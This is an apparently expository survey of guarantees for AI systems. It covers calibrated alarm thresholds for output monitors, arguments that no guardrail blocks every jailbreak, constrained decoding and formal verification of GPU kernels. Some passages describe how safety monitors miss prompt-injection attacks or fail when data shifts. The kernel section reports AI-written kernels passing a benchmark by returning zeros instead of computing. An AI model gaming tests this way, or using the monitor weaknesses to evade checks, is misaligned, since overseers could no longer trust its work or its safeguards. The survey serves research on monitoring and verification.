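Suppose the shop has 99 good replies and accepts false alarms on 5% of good replies. Then k can be at most 4. The shop records each reply's lowest score at any point, sorts these 99 scores, and sets λ to the fifth-lowest. A new good reply causes a false alarm only if its lowest score is below λ, which would put it among the five lowest of all 100. If the new reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, the probability of a false alarm is 5 in 100.

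The 5% is an average over all the samples the shop might have drawn, so a threshold set from an unlucky sample could have a false-alarm rate of, say, 8%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which needs more data but keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen small share of samples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that it takes at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident of a 5% limit. This is because a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have a 5.1% chance of raising no false alarms on 58 safe cases, and a 4.8% chance on 59.

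In the experiments the CRC Monitor kept false alarms within the limit on average. How many bad outputs it caught depended on the verifier. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%, next to those of e-valuator, a more complicated method that weighs the whole history of scores:

| Output | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
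|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way | 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful replies, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

For FineHarm, the verifier had been trained on the same kind of data to spot harm word by word. For the Red Teaming conversations, Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The guarantee on false alarms held in both cases, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. A limit of 20% is also high, because a shop that sent 1,000 good replies a day could have to hold back about 200 of them.

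The same method can limit missed detections instead, but this causes more false alarms. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, had 23 AI judges score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones, and calibrated each judge on half of them at a time. With a limit of 5% on missed detections, every judge blocked everything. This follows from the formula, because 1/(n + 1) is at most 5% only if there are at least 19 malicious instructions to calibrate on, and half of 35 is fewer than that. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

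### When the future differs from the sample

The guarantee assumes that the sample and the future cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. The assumption fails if the shop starts selling furniture or switches to another model, or if somebody searches for wordings that the verifier scores as safe.

Gao tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations to predict whether it will follow an instruction planted by an attacker. Gao used 100 safe cases to set the thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. On 75 new cases from other tasks, two of the monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the first 100, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only about 0.2%.

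A third monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. It still did very well on a common measure, scoring a successful attack higher than a failed one 92% of the time. This can happen because the few highest-scoring harmless cases determine a strict threshold, and most harmful cases can score below those few while still scoring above most harmless ones.

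A monitor can also change the data it receives. In one of Ray's experiments, an agent worked through 389 tasks with and without a judge that could block its actions. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the judge, but five succeeded only with it, apparently because the agent did something different after a block. Similarly, a customer who gets the shop's fixed message instead of an answer will probably rephrase the question, and a sample collected before the monitor was switched on contains no such follow-ups.

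### Whether some prompt always gets through

Before the release of Fable 5, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards generally. Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no amount of testing or repair can guarantee that safeguards will hold. IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026. In its announcement, NIST presents the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

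The argument has three premises. First, every decision an AI system makes is a computation. Second, a guardrail is a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. Third, there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because they can be arbitrarily long.

For a large number n, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. If the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts, somebody could write a program that goes through all pairs of a forbidden prompt and a possible proof, stops at the first pair the checker accepts, and outputs that prompt. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits (20 bits for a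 million). For large n the program is much shorter than n bits, but it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The step from there to guardrails is much weaker. The statement that the checker can't verify is about program length, and a filter can block the prompt without verifying it. A finite filter can even stop every harmful prompt by blocking all prompts. Vassilev's conclusion follows only if the filter must also let harmless prompts through and can't always tell them apart from harmful ones. Vassilev supports this informally by pointing out how ambiguous language is. That seems right given how classifiers behave in use, but the theorem doesn't prove it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from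 Judgment* (Ball, 2025) separately reaches a similar conclusion, proving that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter exists.

Vassilev's list of guardrails includes policy engines, approval workflows and safety interlocks, so the claim, as worded, also covers the refund monitor. But no prompt can make the monitor break its rules, because the proof covers every sequence of calls, whatever text led the agent to make them.

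Ray illustrates the difference between exact rules and judgements of meaning with three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. A monitor can enforce the first two, a daily limit on transfers and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, against every possible sequence of requests, because it only has to add up amounts and remember an event. The third rule forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. To enforce it, the monitor relies on a judge to decide whether a text contains personal data, so the judge's mistakes become the monitor's mistakes.

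Exact rules also have limits if a gatekeeper must judge a whole program in advance. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so clearing it in advance means proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. A fast learned classifier must likewise be wrong or abstain on some programs. A run-time monitor avoids the problem because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do and can stop it when it tries to open the safe.

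For filters that judge meaning, NIST's announcement recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the filters regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when a prompt succeeds. The shop would have to do all this for the classifier that reads its agent's replies, and recalibrate the classifier's threshold whenever the shop's products or model change. The refund monitor needs no update when somebody discovers a new prompt, and its $100 limit per refund holds even when the classifier misses everything.

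## Constrained decoders

A constrained decoder limits the choice of each token as the output is generated, whereas a monitor or classifier checks text the model has already written. The decoder needs an exact definition of a valid output, such as "a JSON object with an order number and a whole number from 1 to 100" (JSON is a common text format for structured data). With such a definition, a short algorithm can guarantee that every finished output is valid, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the tokens.

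### Masking one token at a time

A text is completable if some continuation, possibly empty, makes it a valid output. At each step, the decoder masks every token that would make the text uncompletable, which means setting the model's probability for that token to zero. It also masks the end token unless the text is already valid. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, draws a token and repeats.

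Suppose the output is just a refund amount, and the valid outputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, written without leading zeros. The vocabulary has six tokens: 0, 00, 1, 5, 10 and END.

| Text so far | Allowed tokens | Masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1, 5, 10 | 0, 00, END |
| 1 | 0, 00, 1, 5, END | 10 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 5, END | 00, 10 |
| 10 | 0, END | 00, 1, 5, 10 |
| 11, 15, 50, 51, 55 or 100 | END | all others |

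After "1", the decoder masks only the token 10, which would make 110. After "10", it allows only 0 and END. The model may give 00 a high probability, which would make the refund 1,000 dollars, but the decoder never draws it.

### Soundness and completeness

A decoder is sound if every output it returns is valid. For masking, the proof is by induction, like the one for the refund log. The empty text is completable if at least one valid output exists. If the text is completable before a step, it remains completable afterwards, because the decoder allows only tokens that keep it completable. The decoder therefore always has a token to choose. If the text is valid, it can choose END. Otherwise, it can choose the first token of a continuation that makes the text valid. Every output that ends with END is valid because the decoder allows END only after a valid text.

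*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general algorithm with an even shorter proof. The decoder checks each finished text against the constraint before returning it, so it never returns an invalid text, even if its test for completability is wrong. If that test wrongly accepts a partial text, the decoder wastes time trying to complete it, and if the test wrongly rejects one, the decoder loses valid outputs.

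A decoder is complete if it gives every valid output a probability above zero. Many practical decoders fail this requirement for reasons unrelated to the constraint. For example, a decoder that always takes the most likely token can return only one output per prompt. Nagy and colleagues therefore also define relative completeness, which requires every valid output to be at least as probable with the constraint as without it. They prove that top-k and top-p sampling, two common methods that draw only from the most likely tokens, meet this requirement if the test accepts every completable text.

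The reason is easiest to see with plain sampling. Every beginning of a valid output is completable, because the output itself completes it. The decoder therefore never masks a token in a valid output that the model could write unaided, and rescaling can only raise those tokens' probabilities.

### Outputs that never finish

None of these theorems guarantees that the model will finish its output. The software also stops at a length limit, and the text at that point may be completable but not complete. The refund amount avoids this problem because the decoder forces END after at most three digits. But JSON allows any number of spaces between fields, so a model can keep writing spaces until it reaches the limit.

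Rath (2026) encountered this problem in *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* with a grammar for MLIR, a family of languages used inside compilers for machine learning. A default setting let the model add whitespace anywhere, so it could use up the whole token limit without making progress. Rath specified exactly where whitespace may appear and limited the length of names.

A cut-off output is most dangerous when it looks complete. If the limit stops the model after "10" when it was about to write "100", the shop gets a valid amount that is 90 dollars too low. In a JSON call, the missing closing bracket would reveal the cutoff. In either case, the application should reject any output that didn't end with END.

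### Tokens that straddle symbols

A grammar describes text in terms of symbols such as numbers, names and brackets. Tokens follow different boundaries, because developers choose tokens mainly by how often character sequences occur. One token can therefore contain the end of one symbol and the beginning of the next. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of the token "({", whose first character ends one piece of the paper's grammar and whose second begins another.

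A decoder that ignores this makes two kinds of error. If it checks only the first character of each token, it will allow the token 00 after "10", because the digit 0 is allowed there, and the model could write 1000. If it instead accepts only tokens that match exactly one digit, it will mask the token 10 at the start, although 10 is a valid amount. The model could still write 1 and then 0, but its training data may rarely split the number this way, which could make its later predictions worse.

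Li, Rahili and Zhao use token healing. When a token crosses a boundary, the decoder removes it but keeps the part that completes the current piece. The model then chooses again from only those tokens that begin with that part and continue validly.

### How the decoder computes the mask

For a simple format, a program can compute every mask in advance. It translates the format into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads each character. The automaton for the refund amount needs five states: nothing written yet, "1", a digit from 2 to 9, "10", and a number that can't take another digit. For each state, the program runs every token through the automaton character by character and masks the token if the automaton has no move for one of its characters. Six tokens and five states need 30 checks. Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would need 640,000,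 but the program makes them only once. While the model writes, the decoder looks up the mask for the current state.

JSON brackets can be nested to any depth, so a JSON parser keeps a stack, a list of everything still open with the most recent item on top. The token "]}" is valid only if the top item is a square bracket and the next one is a curly bracket. An incremental parser updates the stack after each token, so it doesn't reread the whole text. But a simple decoder still has to test every token in the vocabulary against the stack at each step.

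Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this repeated testing in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. They prove that for each token, a finite automaton can recognise exactly the parser stacks that accept that token. They merge the automata for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once and returns the complete mask. Compared with earlier methods, theirs computes masks up to 700 times faster for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON, although preparing a complex grammar can take a lot of computation.

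Some faster methods sacrifice accuracy. Li, Dong and colleagues point out that the engine SynCode considers only the first two grammar symbols in each token and so accepts some invalid tokens. In *Weave of Formal Thought*, Bouayad (2026) argues that existing engines generally only approximate the mask for tokens that don't line up with the grammar. Bouayad's engine works with grammars for Tree-sitter, a parsing tool used in code editors, and is designed to be sound and complete for them under standard assumptions about the grammar.

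### From syntax to meaning

A decoder that enforces only a grammar can ensure that every bracket closes, but usually not that every variable is defined. Nagy and colleagues used such a decoder when they asked language models to rewrite short programs in a small language. One model wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls.

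Rules about meaning are harder to apply to unfinished text. In TypeScript, a programming language that checks the types of values, adding a number to a string may be a type error. But after "1 + myString" the model might write ".length", which gives the string's length, a number. The decoder therefore has to check whether at least one continuation would be acceptable.

ChopChop, built by Nagy and colleagues, checks whether the text so far can still become a valid program. It represents all the programs that could result. This set is usually infinite, but it often has a repeating structure that a computer can store as a finite graph with loops. The developer writes functions called pruners, each of which removes the programs that break a certain rule. If any program remains, the text can be completed.

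In one example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written "1+2" so far. The decoder masks "+", because that would make 2, an even number, one of the numbers in the sum. It allows another "2", because the model could still write "1+221".

A pruner for TypeScript's types can't be exact, because the set of correctly typed programs has no finite graph of this kind. Nagy and colleagues wrote one that keeps every correctly typed program but also some incorrect ones. Their decoder may therefore start a program that it can't complete correctly, but the final test stops it from returning a badly typed program.

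The test of the decoder used 72 TypeScript tasks and three small models at five temperatures, which makes 1,080 runs per method. A run counted as a success if its program compiled, even if the program did the wrong thing.

| Method | Runs that produced a compiling program |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 72% |
| Grammar only | 60% |
| ChopChop with types | 86% |
| Earlier tool built only for TypeScript types | 96% |

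The grammar alone worsened the results, probably because it covered only part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. The earlier tool, by Mündler and colleagues, supports more of the language. ChopChop's final test rejects badly typed programs, so many of its failures were presumably runs that reached the 150-second time limit or the token limit.

In one program, a model constrained only by the grammar declared a variable as constant and several lines later wrote code to change its value. The type rules would block the change, but only after the declaration had been written. Nagy and colleagues found that models usually can't recover from such conflicts and at best add useless code such as comments. With CodeLlama-13B, checking types also took 107 to 173 milliseconds per token, compared with 81 milliseconds to generate a token without constraints.

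### When the solver cannot decide

Some properties depend on the values that a program computes. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, consider this unfinished program in C:

```
void foo(int num) {
  int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *x = 16 / num;
```

The program allocates memory and stores the result of a division there. The allocation can fail, and `num` can be zero. Nothing the model writes later can fix either mistake, so the decoder should have stopped the model before it completed this line.

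Their system, AGDecode, translates the unfinished program and the safety rules into logical constraints and sends them to the solver Z3. The question is whether some completion of the program is free of the specified errors. If the solver could always answer, the decoder would be sound and complete. In practice it sometimes runs out of time, and the developer has to choose what happens then:

- In conservative mode, the decoder rejects the token. It remains sound, but it may block valid programs.
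- In speculative mode, it accepts the token and continues, in the hope that a later query will settle whether the whole text is still completable.

Maghera and colleagues ran the speculative mode on 77 programming tasks with CodeLlama-13B and a limit of five seconds per query. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of queries timed out, depending on the temperature. The solver typically identified an invalid token within two milliseconds but took one to two seconds to confirm a valid one.

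Many of the timeouts occurred mid-expression. After "arr[i", for example, the "i" could be a complete index or the start of infinitely many longer expressions. The query is usually much easier once the statement is finished, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the ends of statements and backtracking if a check fails. Their prototype can't backtrack, so when a late check fails, it can't determine which of the unchecked tokens to replace. A program written in speculative mode has a guarantee only if the finished text passes the solver's check.

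Maghera and colleagues proved that the translation into constraints is correct and used the proof assistant Rocq to check what they call the core meta-theorems, which they don't list. The proofs concern a mathematical description of the method, while the experiments ran Python code that calls Z3. A bug in the Python code or in Z3 could let an unsafe program through without contradicting any theorem.

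The same gap exists for the engines that companies use, since no proof about their actual code seems to have been published. Such a proof would be fairly easy for the refund amount, because someone could check the table of masks by hand. But an engine that accepts any JSON schema would need a proof that it translates every feature of the schema language correctly.

### Mismatches between engines and schemas

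Tests from January 2025 show why such a proof would be useful. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared engines on about 10,000 schemas from real software and on the official test suite for JSON Schema, the language developers use to describe valid JSON. The suite has 45 categories, each for a feature such as required fields. The table shows the number of categories in which each open-source engine failed at least once.

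| Engine | Failed to process a schema | Blocked valid output | Allowed invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| Llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted almost all schemas but often failed to enforce their requirements. Guidance rejected many more schemas but almost never allowed invalid output. For the shop, rejection is the better failure, because the developer finds out before the agent serves any customers. If the engine silently ignores the line that limits refunds to 100 dollars, the developer may not notice until the agent issues a refund request for 5,000.

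OpenAI's engine was even more restrictive. It accepted only 9% of the hard schemas from GitHub, but all its outputs for those followed the schema. XGrammar accepted 69%, but its outputs followed the schema for only 41% of those.

Geng and colleagues checked only one output per schema, so they could have missed a fault in the engine if the model happened to write valid JSON anyway. They note that showing that an engine matches a schema exactly would require formal verification, because a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs.

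These engines have changed since then. *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning text into JSON, ran XGrammar inside the serving program vLLM. XGrammar failed to compile 53 of 851 schemas, all because of three unsupported keywords. One of these, "uniqueItems", requires all items in a list to be different. The test is smaller than the official suite and doesn't show whether XGrammar enforced every rule in the other 798 schemas.

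Two correct engines can also behave differently. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that a JSON schema doesn't specify where spaces may appear. Engines differ in where they allow them, and because models are sensitive to spaces, the same model with the same schema may give different answers with different engines.

The grammar or schema must come from the shop or another trusted party, because whoever writes it can force the model to produce almost any text.

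### How masking changes the odds

Masking guarantees valid outputs, but it can make some of them far too likely. Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all its continuations after B are. Without a constraint, the shares of valid outputs would be:

valid outputs starting with A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

valid outputs starting with B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

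Only about 8% of the model's valid outputs start with A (0.009 / 0.109). But both starts are completable, so the decoder masks neither and picks A 90% of the time. After A, it forces the model into one of the few valid continuations. Completeness doesn't prevent this. Every valid output is at least as probable as before, but those starting with A are now 100 times as probable, while the probability of those starting with B is unchanged.

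*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. If the decoder masks invalid digits, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and then only zeros are allowed. The string 00000 therefore gets 1/2, and each of the others gets 1/32.

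The correct probabilities need one more quantity. Let h(y) be the probability that the model, writing freely from the text y, will end with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the probability of the next token v, given that the output will be valid:

p(v | y, valid) = p(v | y) × h(yv) / h(y)

For A this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or about 8%, as it should. Masking treats h(yv) as if it were the same for every completable text. But computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. (BEAVER can bound a similar probability for a single prompt.)

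A simple alternative is to let the model write freely and discard outputs until one is valid. This gives exactly the right probabilities. It takes about nine attempts on average in the example with A and B, but would take a million if only one output in a million were valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a compromise called ASAp, which estimates h and uses the estimates to correct the probabilities.

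The distortion could change how much the refund agent gives a customer. Suppose the model is about to write 500 and begins with the token 5. The decoder allows this, since 5 and 50 are valid amounts, but then it masks 00. The model will probably write 50 or 5 instead, although nobody requested either amount. Geng and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a model is about to write "89,000", the decoder blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000".

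The monitor would deny a 50-dollar refund that the customer hasn't confirmed. But the shop could avoid the problem by adding a valid output that means "no refund", so the grammar doesn't force the model to name an amount. It could also leave the 100-dollar limit out of the grammar. The model would then write 500, and the monitor would deny the call and could return the reason to the model.

### Valid form with wrong content

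A valid output can be wrong even without distortion. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Chavan ran each model in three settings, with no constraint, with Outlines, and with XGrammar. Chavan scored the form of each output separately from its content.

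| Model | Valid form, no constraint | Valid form, XGrammar | Correct content, no constraint | Correct content, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Much of the improvement in content came from correcting the format. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The decoder forced them to write numbers, and those numbers were correct.

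Other mistakes remained. One task needed two function calls, a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without a constraint. The output was still valid because the schema required only one call. This task accounts for the model's entire shortfall with XGrammar. A stricter schema could have required both calls, but it couldn't have ensured that the email made sense. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks for the task, although the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only that the email contained text, so the scores in the last column are too high.

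The percentages are rough because they come from only 14 tasks, all designed by Chavan, but other studies also find that valid form and correct content are separate problems. In *STAGE*, a grammar reduced the share of fields that didn't belong in the schema from 4.7% to 0.6% for Qwen3-4B, while the accuracy of the values fell slightly, from 69.1% to 66.9%. But Geng and colleagues found that constraints slightly raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems, from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

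The gap between valid and correct output is wider for programs. Rath's decoder combined a grammar with rules about types and variables, and retried up to five times if the model misused a variable. With this decoder, 80% of the programs that a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote for matrix calculations passed the compiler's checks. But when Rath ran valid programs on tasks with a known solution, only 36.4% computed the right function.

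The refund call is much simpler than a program, but its values can be wrong too. If the model writes order 7341 instead of 7314, the call still fits the schema. The monitor has to catch the mistake by looking up who placed the order and what the customer confirmed.

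## Numerical kernels

Kernels are the GPU programs that do the billions of multiplications and additions needed to score a token before a decoder can mask it. One kernel may multiply two matrices, and another may compute the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. A kernel is easier to specify than a whole model because a mathematical formula defines the right answer. But the code of a fast kernel looks very different from its formula, and AI models now write kernels faster than people can check them.

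### How threads share the work

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads execute at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs group the threads into blocks, usually of 128 to 1,024, and each block computes one piece of the result. The threads in a block exchange data through a small, fast shared memory. Each thread runs at its own pace, so programmers insert barriers, where a thread waits until all the others in its block have arrived.

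Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, illustrate this with the softmax. In a simple softmax kernel, each thread handles one score. For three scores, thread t does the following:

```
buf[t] = exp(x[t])
barrier
sum = buf[0] + buf[1] + buf[2]
y[t] = buf[t] / sum
```

The list buf is in shared memory. If the scores are 3, 2 and 0, it contains about 20.1, 7.4 and 1 once all threads have reached the barrier. Each thread divides its own number by the total, 28.5, so thread 0 gets a probability of 71%.

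Without the barrier, thread 0 might add up the list before thread 1 has written its 7.4. If that cell still contained 0, thread 0 would compute a probability of 95% instead of 71%. This is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing fixes the order of the accesses. The result depends on timing, so a kernel with a race can pass every test and fail later.

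The simple kernel also has to store every exponential, and it breaks down for a score of 89, whose exponential is too large for the usual number format. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention mechanism, avoids both problems. It reads the scores one at a time and keeps only the largest score so far, m, and a running total, d. For each new score x it computes:

m_new = max(m, x)

d_new = d × exp(m − m_new) + exp(x − m_new)

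Suppose the scores arrive in the order 2, 3, 0. The total is 1, then 1.368, then 1.418. The probability for the score of 3 is exp(3 − 3) / 1.418, again 71%. None of these intermediate numbers appears in the simple kernel, so a proof that the two kernels agree can't compare them line by line.

### Why the order of additions matters

The two kernels agree exactly only on paper, because a GPU rounds. In single precision, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that fit this format are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The order of operations therefore changes the answer:

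(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the standard model of rounding, each operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is at most 2^-24 in size, or about 0.00000006. *TAO* (2025), which describes a way to check neural-network computations, derives bounds for longer calculations from this rule. If a program adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most about

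(n − 1) × 2^-24 × (|x_1| + … + |x_n|)

For the three numbers above, this bound is about 24, and the actual error is 1. The error can be large relative to the total when large numbers cancel. For 4,096 positive numbers, which can't cancel, it is at most about 0.024% of the total. Half precision, with 11 significant binary digits, is much less accurate. If a program keeps adding 1 to a half-precision total, the total stops growing at 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. A well-designed kernel may multiply half-precision numbers but will keep the running total in single precision.

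A fast kernel splits a long sum among many threads, which changes the order of the additions. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimised kernels therefore almost never match the reference bit for bit. Testers have to accept small differences, so they can miss a real bug that causes only a small difference.

### What tests miss

KernelBench, a standard benchmark for AI-written kernels, runs each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size and accepts it if the outputs are close enough to the reference. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), a kernel can pass the softmax test by returning only zeros, because the test uses such long lists that every correct probability is below 0.000005, and the tolerance is 0.0001. Two kernels in that study exploited this kind of loophole and skipped the computation.

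Testing at one size also misses mistakes in indexing. Suppose a kernel processes a list in chunks of 128 and handles an incomplete last chunk wrongly. It will pass a test with 4,096 numbers (exactly 32 chunks) and fail with 4,100. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes such errors and reports that tests with varied sizes and a more precise reference caught all nine faulty kernels in a small collection.

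Some indexing errors have no visible effect. Driscoll and colleagues describe a kernel in which 64 threads read from a shared list of 48 numbers, so 16 threads read past the end. On the three generations of Nvidia GPUs they tried, those threads received zeros and the program continued without an error. Nvidia's checking tool can also miss the problem. The kernel never uses the 16 extra values, so its output is correct today, but nothing guarantees that such reads will remain harmless on future GPUs.

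### An audit of accepted kernels

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) studied how often faulty kernels are accepted, using a public collection from the Dr. Kernel project that they examined in August 2026. Each kernel was an AI-written replacement for an operation in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so they counted a kernel as accepted if the project had recorded a speedup for it. After they removed kernels that their checks didn't apply to or that failed because of the software setup, 2,638 remained.

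Shah and Shrestha put these through ten checks. Some need a tolerance, such as comparing outputs on very large and very small inputs. Among the checks that need no tolerance, a kernel should give exactly the same output five times in a row, and it shouldn't return memory that a later call will overwrite. If the input contains infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the result of an operation like 0/0), the output should contain them in the same places as PyTorch's. Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed at least one check that needs no tolerance, and 62.1% failed at least one of the ten.

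Most of the 39.5% comes from a single fault: in 868 kernels, an infinity or NaN disappeared or changed sign, usually because the kernel returned an ordinary number instead. Without the check for this fault, the share falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement should do what the original does, and that a NaN is a useful warning during training, which such a kernel hides. The argument is fair, but a user whose data never contains infinities or NaNs would not notice the fault. The 8.7% isn't the share of bad kernels for that user either, because it leaves out errors that can only be judged against a tolerance. On more varied inputs, 608 kernels made such errors.

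The obvious objection is that the checks were too strict. Shah and Shrestha tested this in four ways:

- They ran the checks on seven kernels of their own, and all seven passed after they had fixed a missing input check in one. However, they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances.
- They added errors of known size to correct results. Each tolerance was above normal rounding error and below the error of a faulty kernel, though one by a factor of only 1.2.
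- They ran KernelBench's original code on 1,030 of the kernels. It agreed with their copy of the standard test in 98.5% of cases. This shows that they copied the standard test faithfully, but not that their own checks are fair.
- They traced 31 disputed kernels by hand. Sixteen were clearly broken, eight had faults that depended on the tolerance, and seven were out of scope.

The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the audit rejected, and the reverse happened only 14 times. Shah and Shrestha found that 20.2% of the 213 kernels in a second collection failed for reasons other than numerical precision, mostly because they worked at only one size. The exact failure rate depends on the collection and on what counts as broken, but passing the standard test is weak evidence that a kernel is correct.

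### How LARK proves a kernel correct

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write proofs about kernels and Lean checks the proofs.

The specification is a PyTorch program, such as a single line that multiplies two matrices. Agents do much of the translation into Lean. No proof covers this translation, so the researchers test the Lean version against PyTorch on random inputs.

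LARK also needs a machine model, a description in Lean of how a GPU runs a program. The machine's state consists of each thread's registers (its private storage) and position in the program, plus the contents of memory. Each instruction is a function from one state to the next. The researchers compared these functions with the results of real GPUs on random numbers and found that the model wrongly defined one instruction as e^x, when the hardware computes 2^x.

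A fixed program translates the text of each incoming kernel into Lean. It then converts the result back to text and rejects the kernel if any byte differs from the original.

Next comes the check for data races. A model that covered every possible order of thousands of threads would be hopeless to reason about. LARK therefore divides a run into phases, separated by barriers. Let W(u) be the memory locations that thread u writes in a phase and R(u) those it reads. For any two different threads u and v in the same phase, LARK requires that:

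W(u) ∩ W(v) = ∅ and W(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

The condition is that no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes in the same phase. The order of the threads then can't affect the result, so the model can run them one after another. Similar conditions apply to larger groups of threads. Lean checks that the kernel meets these conditions. To conclude that the order doesn't matter when they hold, Zhang and colleagues rely on a general principle from 1975, which they don't prove in Lean.

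The main example is a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines. In each block, 32 threads copy a slice of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the slices, add the result to a running total, and repeat this 16 times. If the programmer forgets the barrier at the end of the loop body, a fast thread can start copying the next slice over one that a slower thread is still reading. The kernel may still pass every test on a particular GPU, if the reads there always happen to finish first. But the write and the read are in the same phase and share a location, so the condition fails, and LARK reports two threads and the location where they collide. Adding the barrier puts the write and the read in different phases, and the proof succeeds.

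The Lean version of the kernel still consists of single instructions and jumps, which makes it hard to reason about. An agent splits it into segments and rewrites repeated instructions as loops. The agent also has to prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one, so a bad rewrite can only make the proof fail.

Agents then prove that the segmented version matches the specification, usually by induction. For the matrix multiplication, a suitable invariant is that after j rounds, each total is the sum of the first 16 × j products. After 16 rounds, it is the sum of all 256, which is the definition of an entry in the matrix product.

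Together, these steps prove the equivalence theorem. For a kernel K and a specification S, it states:

∀x ∀σ. In(σ, x) ⇒ K(σ)↓ and Out(K(σ)) = S(x)

Here x is an input and σ is a starting state of the machine. In(σ, x) means that σ contains x in the agreed places in memory. The arrow ↓ means that the kernel always finishes without an error, and with the same result whatever order the threads run in. Out reads the result from memory. The theorem is therefore that whenever the input is in place, the kernel finishes and outputs what PyTorch's formula defines. Because σ can be any such state, the kernel can't depend on leftover data elsewhere in memory.

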